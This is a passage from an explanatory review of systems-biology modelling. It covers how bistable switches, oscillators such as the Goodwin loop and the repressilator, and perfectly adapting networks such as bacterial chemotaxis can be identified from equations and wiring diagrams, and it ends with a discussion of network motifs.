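The sixth version, pIKE105, glowed while IPTG was present and went dark when it was removed. Its genes inhibit each other in the same arrangement as those of pIKE107, a working version, and the two versions differ only in a short stretch of DNA that controls how much Lac repressor the cell makes. In the supplement, Gardner and Collins list the strength of this stretch, measured with a fluorescent protein in place of the repressor, as 660 for pIKE105 and 5.5 for pIKE107. They also found that the Tet repressor cuts the output of its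 target gene only about 100-fold, compared with about 6,000-fold for the virus's repressor. In pIKE105, the Tet repressor probably could not suppress such strong production of Lac repressor, which left the two genes unbalanced.

The jump was slightly less sharp than the equations predict. Gardner and colleagues grew pTAK117 cells in 13 concentrations of IPTG for 17 hours each. The glow followed a smooth curve up to about 40 micromolar, then rose abruptly. Near that point the cells divided into two groups, one dark and one bright, because random variation in the number of repressor molecules pushed some cells over the threshold but not others. An average over the whole culture would have hidden the two groups and made the response look graded.

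### A switch with no feedback arrow

Every switch so far has had a positive loop visible in its diagram. Markevich and colleagues showed in 2004 that a protein with two phosphorylation sites can be bistable even when the diagram has no feedback arrow. Proteins with two or more sites are common. *Protein Scaffolds Can Enhance the Bistability of Multisite Phosphorylation Systems* mentions nine sites on the yeast protein Sic1 and more than 30 on the receptor EGFR. *Core signalling motif displaying multistability through multi-state enzymes* notes that a cycle of one kinase (an enzyme that adds phosphates) and one phosphatase (an enzyme that removes them) cannot be bistable if the protein has only one site.

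The difference comes from sharing. Let A, B and C be the shares of the protein with no phosphates, one and two. The same kinase carries out both steps from A to B to C, and the same phosphatase carries out both steps back. Each enzyme lets go of the protein after every step. The drawing is a row of three forms with arrows going each way, and no form activates or inhibits an enzyme. But a kinase molecule that is holding A cannot work on B. If A and B compete for the kinase, and C and B compete for the phosphatase, the Michaelis–Menten law gives speeds such as these, where the constants are round numbers chosen for illustration:

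A to B: 20·Kin·A/(1 + 20A + 4B)

B to C: 20·Kin·B/(1 + 20A + 4B)

C to B: 20·Pho·C/(1 + 20C + 4B)

B to A: 20·Pho·B/(1 + 20C + 4B)

Kin and Pho are the amounts of the two enzymes. The competition is in the denominators, where A slows down the step from B to C, and C slows down the step from B to A. When the enzymes are equally abundant, there are three steady states:

| No phosphates (A) | One phosphate (B) | Two phosphates (C) | Stability |
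|---|---|---|---|
| 93.3% | 6.3% | 0.4% | stable |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | unstable |
| 0.4% | 6.3% | 93.3% | stable |

In the first state, about 94 per cent of the kinase is bound to A, so almost none is available to B. The phosphatase is mostly free, and it converts B back to A about 15 times as often as the kinase converts B to C. In the last state, C occupies the phosphatase, the kinase is free, and B is converted to C 15 times as often as it is converted back to A. A rise in C therefore sustains itself, because C occupies the phosphatase and less A is left to occupy the kinase. Linearizing the equations reveals this positive loop, but the diagram has no arrow for it because it runs through the occupied enzymes.

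The cycle also shows hysteresis. If the amount of kinase rises slowly, C stays low until the ratio of kinase to phosphatase reaches about 1.57, then jumps from 4 to 96 per cent. It drops back only when the ratio falls to about 0.64.

These results depend on how tightly each form of the protein binds the enzymes. If B occupied the kinase as much as A does, and the phosphatase as much as C does, each 4 in the formulas would become 20. There would then be one steady state at every ratio of kinase to phosphatase, although the wiring diagram would be the same. The formulas also assume that both enzymes are scarce compared with the protein, which Kim and Tyson found is often untrue in signalling. A modeller would therefore need to know the enzyme amounts before concluding that a real two-site protein is a switch.

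## Checking whether a network oscillates

Counting steady states reveals a switch, but a network that oscillates may have only one steady state. Linearizing the equations around that state, as for a switch, shows whether the network returns to it after a small push. If the network does not return, a simulation will show whether it ends up in a limit cycle or goes somewhere else.

The usual example is a loop that the biologist Brian Goodwin proposed in the 1960s. A gene makes an RNA, X, which leads to a protein, Y, which leads to an inhibitor, Z, which represses the gene. With the constants that Gonze and Ruoff (2020), in *The Goodwin Oscillator and its Legacy*, use to simulate it, the equations are

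dX/dt = 5/(1 + Z^p) − 0.5·X

dY/dt = 5·X − 0.5·Y

dZ/dt = 5·Y − 0.5·Z

where p is the Hill exponent of the repression. If p is 10, the only steady state has Z at about 1.87. Suppose someone raises Z by 1 per cent and holds it there while X and Y settle. X falls by about 10 per cent, Y falls in proportion, and the loop now supplies about 10 per cent less Z. The ratio of the returning change to the original one is the loop gain, g, which is 9.98 here.

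A gain of 9.98 is enough to make the steady state unstable. In the linearized equations, each swing is about 30 per cent larger than the one before. When Gonze and Ruoff simulated the full equations, the network reached a steady rhythm and returned to it after a sudden rise in X, so it has a limit cycle. If p is 4 and everything else stays the same, the gain is 3.98, each swing is about 40 per cent as large as the one before, and the network settles to its steady state.

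### Why three steps need a gain of 8

When the amount of X rises and falls in a small wave, Y follows with a lag, because Y takes time to build up and decay. A slow wave passes through the step almost unchanged, but a fast wave lags more, by up to a quarter of a cycle, and shrinks because Y has less time to respond. If the lag is an angle θ, where a full cycle is 360°, Y's wave is cos θ times as large as it would be if X changed slowly.

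A disturbance keeps going if the wave returns to its starting point in step with itself and at least as large as before. The inhibition turns the wave upside down, which shifts it by half a cycle, so the steps must delay it by the other half. With three equal steps, each must delay the wave by 60°. Each step then halves the wave, because cos 60° is 1/2, and the three together shrink it to an eighth of its size. The loop gain must therefore be above 8 for the disturbance to grow. With four equal steps, each delays the wave by 45° and together they shrink it to a quarter, so the gain must be above 4. With two equal steps, each would have to delay the wave by 90°, which would shrink it to nothing, so no gain is large enough.

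The algebra gives the same answer. In a loop of n steps whose components all decay at the rate c, a disturbance changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ satisfies

(λ + c)^n = −g·c^n

The solution that grows fastest, or shrinks most slowly, has the real part

c·(g^(1/n)·cos(π/n) − 1)

The disturbance grows if the real part is positive, which requires g > 1/cos(π/n)^n. With two steps, the real part is −c at any gain.

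| Steps in the loop | Gain needed to oscillate |
|---|---|
| 2 | no gain is enough |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.89 |
| 6 | 2.37 |
| 8 | 1.88 |

Engineers call this the secant criterion, because 1/cos is the secant. Sontag, in *A notion of passivity gain and a generalization of the "secant condition"*, compares it with a cruder test that guarantees stability only while the gain is below 1. The secant criterion allows a higher gain because it accounts for the lags. According to *A passivity-based approach to stability of spatially distributed systems*, Kholodenko applied it outside gene networks, to work out when a MAP kinase cascade with negative feedback would settle.

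The figures in the table assume that all the components decay at the same rate. For three steps with decay rates c1, c2 and c3, the gain must be above

(c1 + c2 + c3)·(1/c1 + 1/c2 + 1/c3) − 1

The Hill exponent a three-component loop needs to oscillate is 8 if the decay rates are equal and 24.2 if one component decays ten times as fast as the other two. *On the functional diversity of dynamical behaviour* shows that the required exponent is lowest when the rates are equal, so 8 is a lower bound. A loop with one very fast component behaves almost as if that component were absent.

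Linearization covers only small disturbances, but the result for two steps also holds for large ones, as Othmer (1976) proved in *The Qualitative Dynamics of a Class of Biochemical Control Circuits*. On a graph of one component's amount against the other's, a repeating cycle is a closed curve. The states inside the curve would have to stay inside it, so the area they cover could not change. But because both components decay, the area covered by any set of states shrinks over time. A two-step loop therefore cannot repeat a cycle, however strong the repression.

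### Goodwin's claim

In Goodwin's loop, the gain equals the exponent p multiplied by the share of the gene's output that Z suppresses. That share is always less than 1, so the gain is less than p, and the loop can oscillate only if p is above 8. Griffith (1968) analysed this kind of repression in *Mathematics of cellular control processes I. Negative feedback to one gene*, and Gonze and Ruoff credit Griffith with deriving the condition.

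Goodwin's first model, from 1963, had only X and Y but did oscillate, because he assumed that the cell removes each of them at a constant speed however little is left. This assumption avoids the shrinking areas in Othmer's argument, but it also allows the amounts to become negative. The model behaves like a pendulum without friction, in that a push permanently changes the size of the swing, so the network does not return to a fixed rhythm. Goodwin then added Z and made removal proportional to the amount. He simulated this version on an analog computer, which represents variables as voltages, and in 1965 he reported sustained oscillations even at an exponent of 1.

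Gonze and Ruoff attribute that result to numerical artefacts. At an exponent of 1 the gain is below 1, and in the linearized equations each swing is less than 3 per cent as large as the one before, so a second swing would be hard to see. Like Goodwin, Morales and McKay were misled, reporting a stable rhythm in 1967 from an analog simulation of a four-step loop. Walter simulated the same equations on a digital computer in 1971 and found only heavily damped swings. Othmer then showed that the steady state of that loop is stable.

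### Oscillating with realistic constants

An exponent above 8 is hard to justify biologically. *The Goodwin Model* (Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé, 2013) reports that the usual explanations for steep repression, such as several repressor molecules binding together to the same gene, rarely give exponents above 3 or 4. To oscillate, a loop with an exponent of 4 needs at least five equal steps, and a loop with an exponent of 2 needs at least eight. Many real loops have intermediate steps that the diagram omits.

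Saturated removal also helps a network oscillate. If the enzyme that breaks down Z is nearly saturated, Z must increase a lot to balance a small rise in production. For example, if Z is at nine times the enzyme's Km, a 1 per cent rise in production raises Z by about 10 per cent. The loop gain can then pass 8 with an exponent of 1. Gonze and Ruoff report that Bliss and colleagues found sustained oscillations at that exponent in 1982 by making one removal step saturable, and that the decay rates then did not have to be nearly equal.

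Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé looked for a mechanism that could produce the steep curve. They replaced the Hill function with a protein that activates the gene until the enzyme Z has phosphorylated all of the protein's sites. With ten sites and suitable constants, the response closely matched a steep Hill curve, and the network oscillated with nearly the same period as Goodwin's equations, about 40 time units. To get the match, they had to make the last dephosphorylation step much faster than the others, and they found no experimental evidence that cells do this.

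Slowing every phosphorylation and dephosphorylation step by the same factor leaves the steady-state response unchanged, because the forward and backward reactions still balance at the same point. When the steps were 100 times slower, the period rose to 54. At 1,000 times slower the swings were much smaller, and at 10,000 times slower the network settled to a steady state. A biologist who had measured the response curve perfectly, but not how quickly the protein reaches it, could not have told these cases apart.

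A delay can have the opposite effect and let a short loop oscillate. *Simplified Models of Biological Networks* (Sneppen, Krishna and Semsey, 2010) describes a protein that represses its own gene. The protein's level holds steady if the delay between repression and its effect is short, and oscillates if the delay is longer than a critical value. With a loop gain of 2, the critical delay is about 1.2 times the protein's average lifetime. The paper cites an estimate by Hirata and colleagues that the cell takes about 25 minutes to make Hes1, a protein that represses its own gene and oscillates. *Implementable state feedback for two-gene regulatory networks* (2026) shows that a loop of two genes can also oscillate if the equations include delays and the loop gain is above 1. So the rule that two-step loops never oscillate applies to pairs of quick reactions, but to few pairs of genes.

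### One diagram, settling and oscillating

Tyson and colleagues give an example in which the strength of the signal decides whether a network oscillates. A signal S makes the cell produce X, X activates Y, active Y activates R, and active R speeds up the breakdown of X. Their equations, with YP and RP for the active shares of Y and R, are

dX/dt = S − 0.01·X − 10·RP·X

dYP/dt = 0.1·X·(1 − YP)/(1.01 − YP) − 0.2·YP/(0.01 + YP)

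dRP/dt = 0.1·YP·(1 − RP)/(1.01 − RP) − 0.05·RP/(0.01 + RP)

The review prints a plus sign before the last term of the first equation, but R removes X in this network, so the sign must be a minus. There is one steady state at every signal strength, and active R at that state is roughly S/20. Linearizing there gives the loop gain, and the formula for unequal rates gives the gain the loop would need:

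| Signal S | Loop gain | Gain needed | Active R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 57 | settles at 0.01 |
| 2 | 291 | 93 | swings between 0.01 and 0.28 |
| 7 | 716 | 932 | settles at 0.35 |

The loop gain is highest at S = 7, where the network settles. At that signal the cell breaks down X so quickly that X adjusts about 700 times as fast as R. So X follows R almost instantly, and the three-step loop acts much like a two-step loop.

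The network oscillates when S is between about 0.26 and 5.9. As S enters this range from either end, disturbances begin to grow instead of dying away in ever smaller swings. This change is a Hopf bifurcation. The steady state becomes unstable and a cycle appears around it, whereas in the saddle-node bifurcation of a switch, the steady state disappears.

In this example the swings are tiny at first and grow as S moves further past the limit, so the Hopf bifurcation is supercritical. Othmer found the same pattern in a loop of five steps with an exponent of 4. As the inhibitor bound its target more tightly, the swings grew sharply from nothing and then levelled off, while the period stayed constant to within about 5 per cent.

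If the bifurcation is subcritical, large oscillations appear abruptly. This happens in another of Tyson and colleagues' networks, in which X turns into R and R speeds up the conversion. They point out that this matters to a cell because a tiny oscillation may be too weak to have any effect. The large oscillation also continues when the signal moves slightly back past the point where the oscillation began, so it stops at a different signal level from the one at which it started.

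### The repressilator

Tyson and colleagues mention the repressilator, a network that Elowitz and Leibler built in bacteria to see whether a loop designed from equations would oscillate in a living cell. Its three genes each make a repressor. LacI shuts off the gene for TetR, TetR shuts off the gene for the viral repressor CI, and CI shuts off the gene for LacI. Three inhibitions make a negative loop. Gonze and Ruoff report that Fraser and Tiwari simulated rings like this in the 1970s and found that those with an odd number of genes could oscillate under a wide range of conditions.

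Elowitz and Leibler wrote six equations, one for each RNA and each protein, to find out which constants to change. They did not expect the equations to describe the cell accurately. In the equations, oscillation was more likely with strong production, steep repression, little leak (production from a repressed gene), and proteins that decay about as fast as their RNAs. An RNA in *E. coli* lasts about two minutes, but a repressor can last more than an hour.

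Elowitz and Leibler used artificial control regions (promoters) that are strong but that a repressor can shut off almost completely, and they added a short tag to each repressor that marks it for destruction. In earlier experiments, such a tag had cut the half-life of part of the CI protein from more than 60 minutes to about 4. The tag could easily have determined whether the network oscillated. With the other constants from their simulations, including an exponent of 2 and a leak of a thousandth of full production, the steady state is narrowly stable if the repressors have a half-life of 60 minutes and clearly unstable if it is 4 minutes, although the wiring diagram is the same in both cases.

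A fourth gene made a fluorescent protein whenever TetR was scarce. The whole culture appeared to give only a single damped swing, since the cells cannot synchronize with one another. Elowitz and Leibler therefore filmed individual cells as they grew into colonies, and tracked at least 100 lines of descent in each of three films. At least 40 per cent of the cells oscillated, with an average of 160 minutes between peaks and a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, faster than they oscillated, so they passed the state of the oscillation on to their descendants, but the similarity between sister cells typically halved within about 95 minutes.

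The differential equations predict a regular rhythm, but in a stochastic simulation of the same network, the oscillations stayed correlated for only about two periods. The small numbers of molecules may therefore explain much of the irregularity in the cells. Researchers later made the circuit far more regular by removing some of its features rather than adding controls, and it then kept a steady rhythm in single cells for hundreds of generations.

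### Adding a positive loop

An oscillation needs a negative loop, but many natural oscillators, such as the MPF system in frog eggs, also contain a positive one. Positive loops through Wee1 and Cdc25 give MPF its two cyclin thresholds. Active MPF also causes the cell to destroy cyclin, and this negative loop makes MPF switch on and off repeatedly. MPF turns on when cyclin reaches the upper threshold and stays on until cyclin falls to the lower one. The cell then has to make enough cyclin to reach the upper threshold again.

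A positive loop also lets a network oscillate without a third step. In one of Tyson and colleagues' examples, R promotes its own production and that of an inhibitor, X, which speeds up R's removal. At a signal of 0.2, a small excess of R near the steady state grows about ten times as fast as X decays. R therefore moves far from the steady state before X can pull it back, and the two proteins oscillate.

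Tsai and colleagues (2008) compared the two designs in computer models. In oscillators with only a negative loop, it was generally difficult to change the frequency without also changing the size of the swing. When they added a positive loop, the frequency could vary widely while the swing stayed nearly constant. A heart, for example, must beat faster or slower without its beats becoming much weaker. The frog egg's cyclin thresholds may explain the difference, because they fix how far the cyclin level must move, while the speed at which the cell makes cyclin largely fixes how long the climb takes. Tsai and colleagues also found that oscillators with both loops worked over a wider range of constants, which should make them easier to evolve. These model results do not show that evolution added the positive loops for this reason.

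### A clock with the wrong diagram

A model can pass all of these tests and still describe the wrong mechanism. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, keep a daily rhythm with the help of three proteins called KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. In 1998, Ishiura and colleagues found that excess KaiC represses its own gene, and proposed that this negative feedback loop produces the rhythm. The diagram was plausible, since making a protein takes time and a delayed negative loop can oscillate. A modeller could have chosen constants that gave it a 24-hour period.

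In 2005, Nakajima and colleagues mixed the three purified proteins in a test tube with ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy and phosphates. With no genes present and no new protein being made, the phosphorylation of KaiC still rose and fell about once a day, and the period hardly changed with temperature. When they used mutant forms of KaiC that speed up or slow down the clock in living cells, the periods in the tube were consistent with those in the cells. This is strong evidence that reactions among the proteins set the period. The loop through the gene may still make the rhythm more reliable in a growing cell, but the rhythm does not depend on it.

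### Where linearization stops

Linearization does not show how large an oscillation will become. At S = 2 in Tyson and colleagues' three-step network, the linearized equations predict swings that double in size about every 15 time units without limit, eventually making the amount of active R negative. In the full equations, the growth stops because the enzymes saturate and active R must stay between 0 and 1. Only simulation gives the range over which active R oscillates, 0.01 to 0.28.

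Linearization also cannot detect another stable state, or a stable cycle, away from the steady state under study. Near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, for example, the steady state can be stable while a large oscillation is also possible at the same signal. A modeller who only linearized the equations would conclude that the network settles, but a large enough push would make the cell oscillate. Modellers usually guard against this by simulating the network from many starting points, although they can still miss a state that few starting points lead to.

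If a single negative loop passes the linear test, it probably settles from any starting point. For the five-step loop, Othmer found that the range of constants for which the steady state passes the test was almost the same as the range for which he could prove that the loop always settles. The proof does not cover networks that also contain positive loops, where several stable states or cycles are much more common.

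## Checking whether a network adapts

In the tests for switches and oscillations, the signal stays constant. To test for adaptation, the modeller lets the network settle, raises the signal in one step and holds it there, then records how far the response moves and how closely it returns to its starting level. The response may return by coincidence at one set of constants, so the modeller repeats the test with others.

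The final level of a network's output is not enough to show whether the network adapts. Tyson and colleagues describe a network in which R shuts down the enzyme that makes it, and the signal S is the rate at which the cell uses up R. With their constants, a threefold rise in S, from 0.5 to 1.5, lowers R only from 0.51 to 0.49. But R makes no temporary jump, so they call this homeostasis, a kind of imperfect adaptation.

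In their example of perfect adaptation, the signal makes the cell produce both R and a second protein, X, and X speeds up the removal of R:

dR/dt = k1·S − k2·X·R

dX/dt = k3·S − k4·X

At steady state, X is k3·S/k4 and R is k1·k4/(k2·k3), so R does not depend on the signal S. With k1 and k2 at 2 and k3 and k4 at 1, R settles at 1. If S doubles from 1 to 2, the production of R doubles immediately, but X takes time to build up. R climbs to about 1.42 within half a time unit, then falls back to 1 as X continues to rise.

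Changing the constants changes the level R returns to, but R still returns to it. If k1 is 4, for example, R settles at 2 both before and after the signal doubles.

### The same arrows without adaptation

Suppose the production of X levels off as the signal gets stronger, so that k3·S becomes S/(1 + S). X then settles at S/(1 + S) and R at 1 + S. When the signal rises from 1 to 2, R rises from 2 to about 3.1, then settles at 3. The signal still promotes R and X, and X still removes R, so the wiring diagram does not change.

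The production of R might level off as well. The table gives the steady level of R for four combinations:

| Signal's effect on R | Signal's effect on X | R at S = 1 | R at S = 2 | R at S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S | S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2S | S/(1 + S) | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 2S/(1 + S) | S/(1 + S) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2S/(1 + S) | S/(2 + S) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

The network in the third row adapts perfectly, but only because both effects reach half their maximum at the same signal strength. In the fourth row, one of these two half-maximum constants is 2 instead of 1, and R no longer returns to its starting level. A modeller who tried only the values in the third row would wrongly conclude that the network adapts reliably. In a cell, two such constants would usually belong to different proteins, and nothing obvious would keep them equal.

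### A component that adds up the error

In the first row of the table, X responds to the signal but not to R, so it cannot correct a change in R that the signal did not cause. If the cell also removed R by a second route, at a rate of 2R, the steady level of R would become S/(1 + S), and R would no longer adapt.

A feedback design avoids this problem. Let C be the output and B a protein that speeds up its removal:

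dC/dt = S − B·C

dB/dt = C − 1

C promotes the production of B, and the cell removes B at a constant rate of 1, regardless of how much B there is. This can happen if the enzyme that breaks down B is saturated, as *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes.

Suppose S is 1, so B and C are both 1, and the signal then doubles:

1. C rises above 1, because the cell now makes it faster than B removes it.
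2. The cell makes B faster than it removes it, so B starts to accumulate.
3. The extra B speeds up the removal of C. C peaks at about 1.5 and starts to fall.
4. B keeps growing as long as C is above 1, even slightly.
5. B can stop changing only when C is exactly 1, which happens when B has reached 2.

The error is the difference between C and 1. At any moment, the change in B equals the total error accumulated so far, or the integral of the error, so engineers call this arrangement integral feedback. It also corrects disturbances unrelated to the signal. If a second route removes C at a speed of 0.5·C, B settles 0.5 lower and C still returns to 1. The correction fails only if the second route is so fast that C stays below 1 even with no B left.

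The design depends on the cell removing B at a constant speed. If the enzyme is not fully saturated, the speed varies with B as B/(K + B), where K is the enzyme's Km. When K is 0.01, doubling the signal raises the steady level of C from 0.990 to 0.995, which an experimenter would probably not notice. When K is 1, the same doubling raises C from 0.62 to 0.73.

### Bacterial chemotaxis

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It moves towards food by changing how often it tumbles. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains the fast part of the mechanism. Receptors on the cell's surface are active some of the time, and active receptors lead to the phosphorylation of a protein, CheY, which then makes the motor tumble the cell. An attractant makes the receptors less active, so the bacterium tumbles less and its runs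 get longer. As the bacterium adapts, the tumbling frequency returns to its earlier value, so it can detect the next change.

The slow part is methylation. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB takes the groups off. Older models produced adaptation by assuming that the constants had exactly the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that does not need such tuning. They assumed that CheR works at saturation, so it attaches methyl groups at a constant speed, and that CheB acts only on active receptors. If M is the amount of methylated receptor and A is the receptors' total activity, the simplest version of their model is

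dM/dt = VR − VB·A/(Kb + A)

where VR and VB are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and Kb is the activity at which CheB runs at half speed. When attractant arrives, A falls and CheB slows down, while CheR continues as before. Methyl groups accumulate and raise the activity until the two speeds match again, at

A = Kb·VR/(VB − VR)

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so the activity always returns to the same level. M plays the same role as B in the example above. The mechanism depends on whether CheB acts on every methylated receptor or only on the active ones, which an ordinary arrow from CheB to the receptor would not show. If CheB acted on all of them, its speed would depend on M, and M would no longer be a running total of the error.

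Barkai and Leibler tested a more detailed model, with several methylation sites on each receptor, by altering its constants at random. When they doubled or halved every constant at once, more than 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Changing most rate constants one at a time, even by several orders of magnitude, had little effect on how precisely the model adapted. But the time it took to adapt, about 10 minutes with the original constants, varied substantially.

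The steady activity is not robust either. If VB is four times VR, the activity settles at a third of Kb. Doubling the amount of CheR triples it to Kb, although the network still adapts perfectly at the new level. If VR were as large as VB or larger, the formula would give no steady level, because CheB could never remove methyl groups as fast as CheR adds them.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the model in living bacteria by systematically changing the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins. The steady-state behaviour and the adaptation time varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not, as Barkai and Leibler had predicted. This is better evidence than a match at one set of protein amounts, because a finely tuned network should have lost its precision when the amounts changed. Similarly, genetically identical bacteria were already known to differ in how often they tumble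 and how long they take to adapt, although they all adapt. Barkai and Leibler explain these differences by random variation in scarce proteins such as CheR. Their model also predicts that tumbling frequency and adaptation time vary together, as experimenters had observed.

*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's model has integral control built into it. The paper also argued that any network that adapts perfectly without tuning needs some form of integral control.

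That claim seems to conflict with the network of R and X, which has no feedback from R. But subtracting twice the second equation from the first gives

d(R − 2X)/dt = 2X·(1 − R)

so the quantity R − 2X stops changing only when R is 1. No single protein keeps the running total, but a combination of two does. In the version where only X's production levels off, the same subtraction leaves S in the equation, and the combination no longer tracks the error.

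### Searching every network of three components

Networks with several wiring diagrams can therefore adapt. In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) set out to find all such diagrams for networks of three enzymes. Enzyme A receives the signal, C gives the output, and B regulates the other two. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on each of the three, including itself, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683, possible diagrams. They excluded the 3,645 in which the signal cannot reach the output and simulated each of the other 16,038 with 10,000 sets of constants, about 160 million simulations in total.

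Each simulation raised the signal by 20 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.6. A network counted as adapting if its output moved by more than 20 per cent and then settled within 2 per cent of its starting level. About 0.01 per cent of the simulations met both conditions, and 395 topologies met them with more than 10 of their 10,000 sets of constants.

The thresholds are a matter of choice. The network of R and X would fail this test, although its adaptation is exact, because a 20 per cent rise in the signal raises R by less than 10 per cent. No choice of constants would change this, since R cannot rise by a larger percentage than its production does. A looser standard for the final level may also be appropriate, since *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that exact adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation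 may be good enough for a cell.

No network of two enzymes adapted, and neither did any with only two links. The simplest that did were 11 networks with three links each. All 395 topologies contained at least one of two designs:

- In a negative feedback loop with a buffer, C acts on B, and B acts back on C, either directly or through A. The enzymes that activate and deactivate B are both saturated, so B accumulates the error, as in the example of integral feedback.
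- In an incoherent feedforward loop, A acts on C in two opposing ways, once directly and once through B. The enzyme that activates B is saturated and the one that deactivates it is far from saturated, which keeps B proportional to A. The two effects on C then cancel. X does the same job in the network with R.

The two designs need opposite rate laws for the deactivation of B, but a wiring diagram would show that deactivation the same way for both, if at all.

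Having a suitable loop does not make a network adapt. Of the 16,038 topologies, 11,070 contained a negative feedback loop, but only 389 of those were among the 395. Of the 2,916 with an incoherent feedforward loop, 229 were among the 395. Even networks that can adapt do so only with some sets of constants. Ma and colleagues show how extra links make some of the simplest networks more reliable, but the best of these examples adapted with only 133 of its 10,000 sets. These figures depend on the wide ranges they sampled, with each Km anywhere from 0.001 to 100.

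Ma and colleagues got similar results with mass-action equations and with steeper responses. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* repeated the search with gene networks, using the same 16,038 topologies and three rules for combining inputs, and found the same two families.

The chemotaxis network belongs to the feedback family, with methylation as the buffer. The feedforward family did consistently better in the simulations, but in 2009 Ma and colleagues knew of no clear case of a living system using it to adapt well. They suggest that steep responses may be part of the reason. Steep responses help saturate the enzymes acting on a buffer, but they make it harder to keep B proportional to A.

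### Networks of any size

Cells contain networks of hundreds of components, far too many for a search like this. *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* (Araujo and Liotta, 2018) uses algebra instead. Linearizing the equations at a steady state shows how far a small change in the signal shifts the final output. The shift is zero only if a determinant built from the slopes of the rate laws is zero. This determinant is a sum, and each term multiplies the links along one route from input to output by the effects that the components off that route have on themselves and on one another.

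In the example of B and C, the sum has one term, the effect of B on its own rate of change. This term is zero if the cell removes B at a constant speed, and nonzero if the removing enzyme is only partly saturated. A network of 10 components can have 362,880 terms, which must add up to zero at every signal strength.

Araujo and Liotta proved that this can happen without tuning in only two ways. Either a term is zero because it contains a component like B, which they call an opposer, or a group of terms cancels because components on parallel routes respond in step, as X does. They call these parallel components balancers. Every network that adapts perfectly without tuning is therefore a combination of opposer modules and balancer modules, and Ma and colleagues' two designs are the simplest cases. A network needs at least five components to combine both kinds, so a search of three-component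 networks could not have found one that does. Their paper *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures* (2023) defends this approach against alternatives and points out that, until recently, all the known designs had fewer than five interacting molecules.

A biologist can use the theorem to rule networks out. If a diagram is complete and does not break down into these modules, the network cannot adapt perfectly except by tuning. Araujo and Liotta state that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a network that does break down into these modules may still fail to adapt. The relevant components must also have the right rate laws, and the steady state must be stable, which a negative feedback loop does not guarantee. In the example of B and C, the steady state is stable at every signal strength, but when S is 0.2, each swing after a disturbance is about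 half as large as the one before. A further delay in the loop could make the swings grow, and C would then never settle at 1.

*Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* (2026) describes SLInG, a program that looks for the simplest networks that would produce a given behaviour. When the task was adaptation, it found 31 of the 395 topologies, all in the two families. According to the paper, it found only 31 because it favours networks with few links, and a user could relax that constraint or run the search for longer to find more. Because the search was for simple three-component networks, the result cannot show which of the larger combinations cells use.

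## What can be concluded from the wiring alone

With Araujo and Liotta's theorem, a biologist can use a complete wiring diagram to rule out untuned adaptation without knowing any rate constants. Biologists disagree about how much else they can learn from wiring alone. Some argue that certain patterns have characteristic functions, but others have found that the same pattern can behave in opposite ways.

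### Network motifs

Uri Alon's group introduced the idea of a network motif, a small pattern of connections that occurs more often in a real network than in randomized versions where each component keeps its number of links. Evolution may have favoured such a pattern for what it does. Researchers hoped that motifs would resemble the logic gates in an electronic circuit, so that anyone who knew what each motif does could work out what a large network does.

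The best-studied motif is the feed-forward loop, in which a protein X acts on Z both directly and through Y. Despite its name, it contains no feedback, because neither Y nor Z acts on X. The loop is coherent if the two routes have the same sign and incoherent if they have opposite signs. Mangan and Alon analysed both kinds in 2003, and *The Regulatory Network of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* summarizes what such studies found. Incoherent loops speed up the response of Z and coherent loops delay it, in both cases only when the signal changes in one direction.

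Suppose X activates Z and Y, and Y represses Z. Before Y builds up, the cell makes Z at its full rate, say five times the final rate. Z then reaches half of its final level in about 0.11 of its average lifetime, compared with 0.69 if the cell made it at the final rate from the start. In a coherent loop where Z needs both X and Y, the delay comes when X appears. If either protein is enough, the delay comes when X disappears, because the cell keeps making Z until Y has decayed.

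*Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026) states that each network motif has its own role in processing information, and that researchers have tested these roles in living cells. For example, a protein that represses its own gene reaches its steady level sooner than one that does not, and its level varies less from cell to cell.

### The bi-fan study

The bi-fan is a motif of four genes in which X and Y both regulate Z and W. It was the most overrepresented motif in the gene networks of both *E. coli* and yeast when researchers compared them with randomized networks that allowed for the distance between genes. *Network motifs* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) used the bi-fan to test whether a motif has a characteristic behaviour.

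The researchers made four variants, A to D, from examples in yeast with different combinations of activation and repression. In variant C, X and Y both activate their targets, and a target needs both of them. A fifth variant, C′, has the same arrows and signs as C, but either activator is enough. Each model had about 30 differential equations, which described regulators binding to DNA, an enzyme copying the gene into RNA, and the cell making protein from the RNA. All the models used the same kinetic constants.

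Ingram and colleagues first held the inputs steady, with both high or with one high and the other low or absent. They then switched both inputs on for an hour, and finally switched on one input for an hour followed by the other. With steady inputs, variant A passed its two inputs through as two outputs. C behaved as an AND gate and C′ as an OR gate, so with only one input on, C was off and C′ was on. With pulsed inputs, the variants also differed in how much protein they made, how steeply its level rose and when it peaked.

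Ingram and colleagues concluded that knowing the connections gives little insight into what a motif does. Their results support this more strongly for diagrams without signs for activation and repression than for diagrams with them. Variants A to D have different arrangements of activation and repression, which an ordinary wiring diagram would show. Only C and C′ have the same signed diagram but behave in opposite ways. The rate constants came from earlier work that relied on measurements of a virus that infects bacteria, so the exact curves may not apply to yeast.

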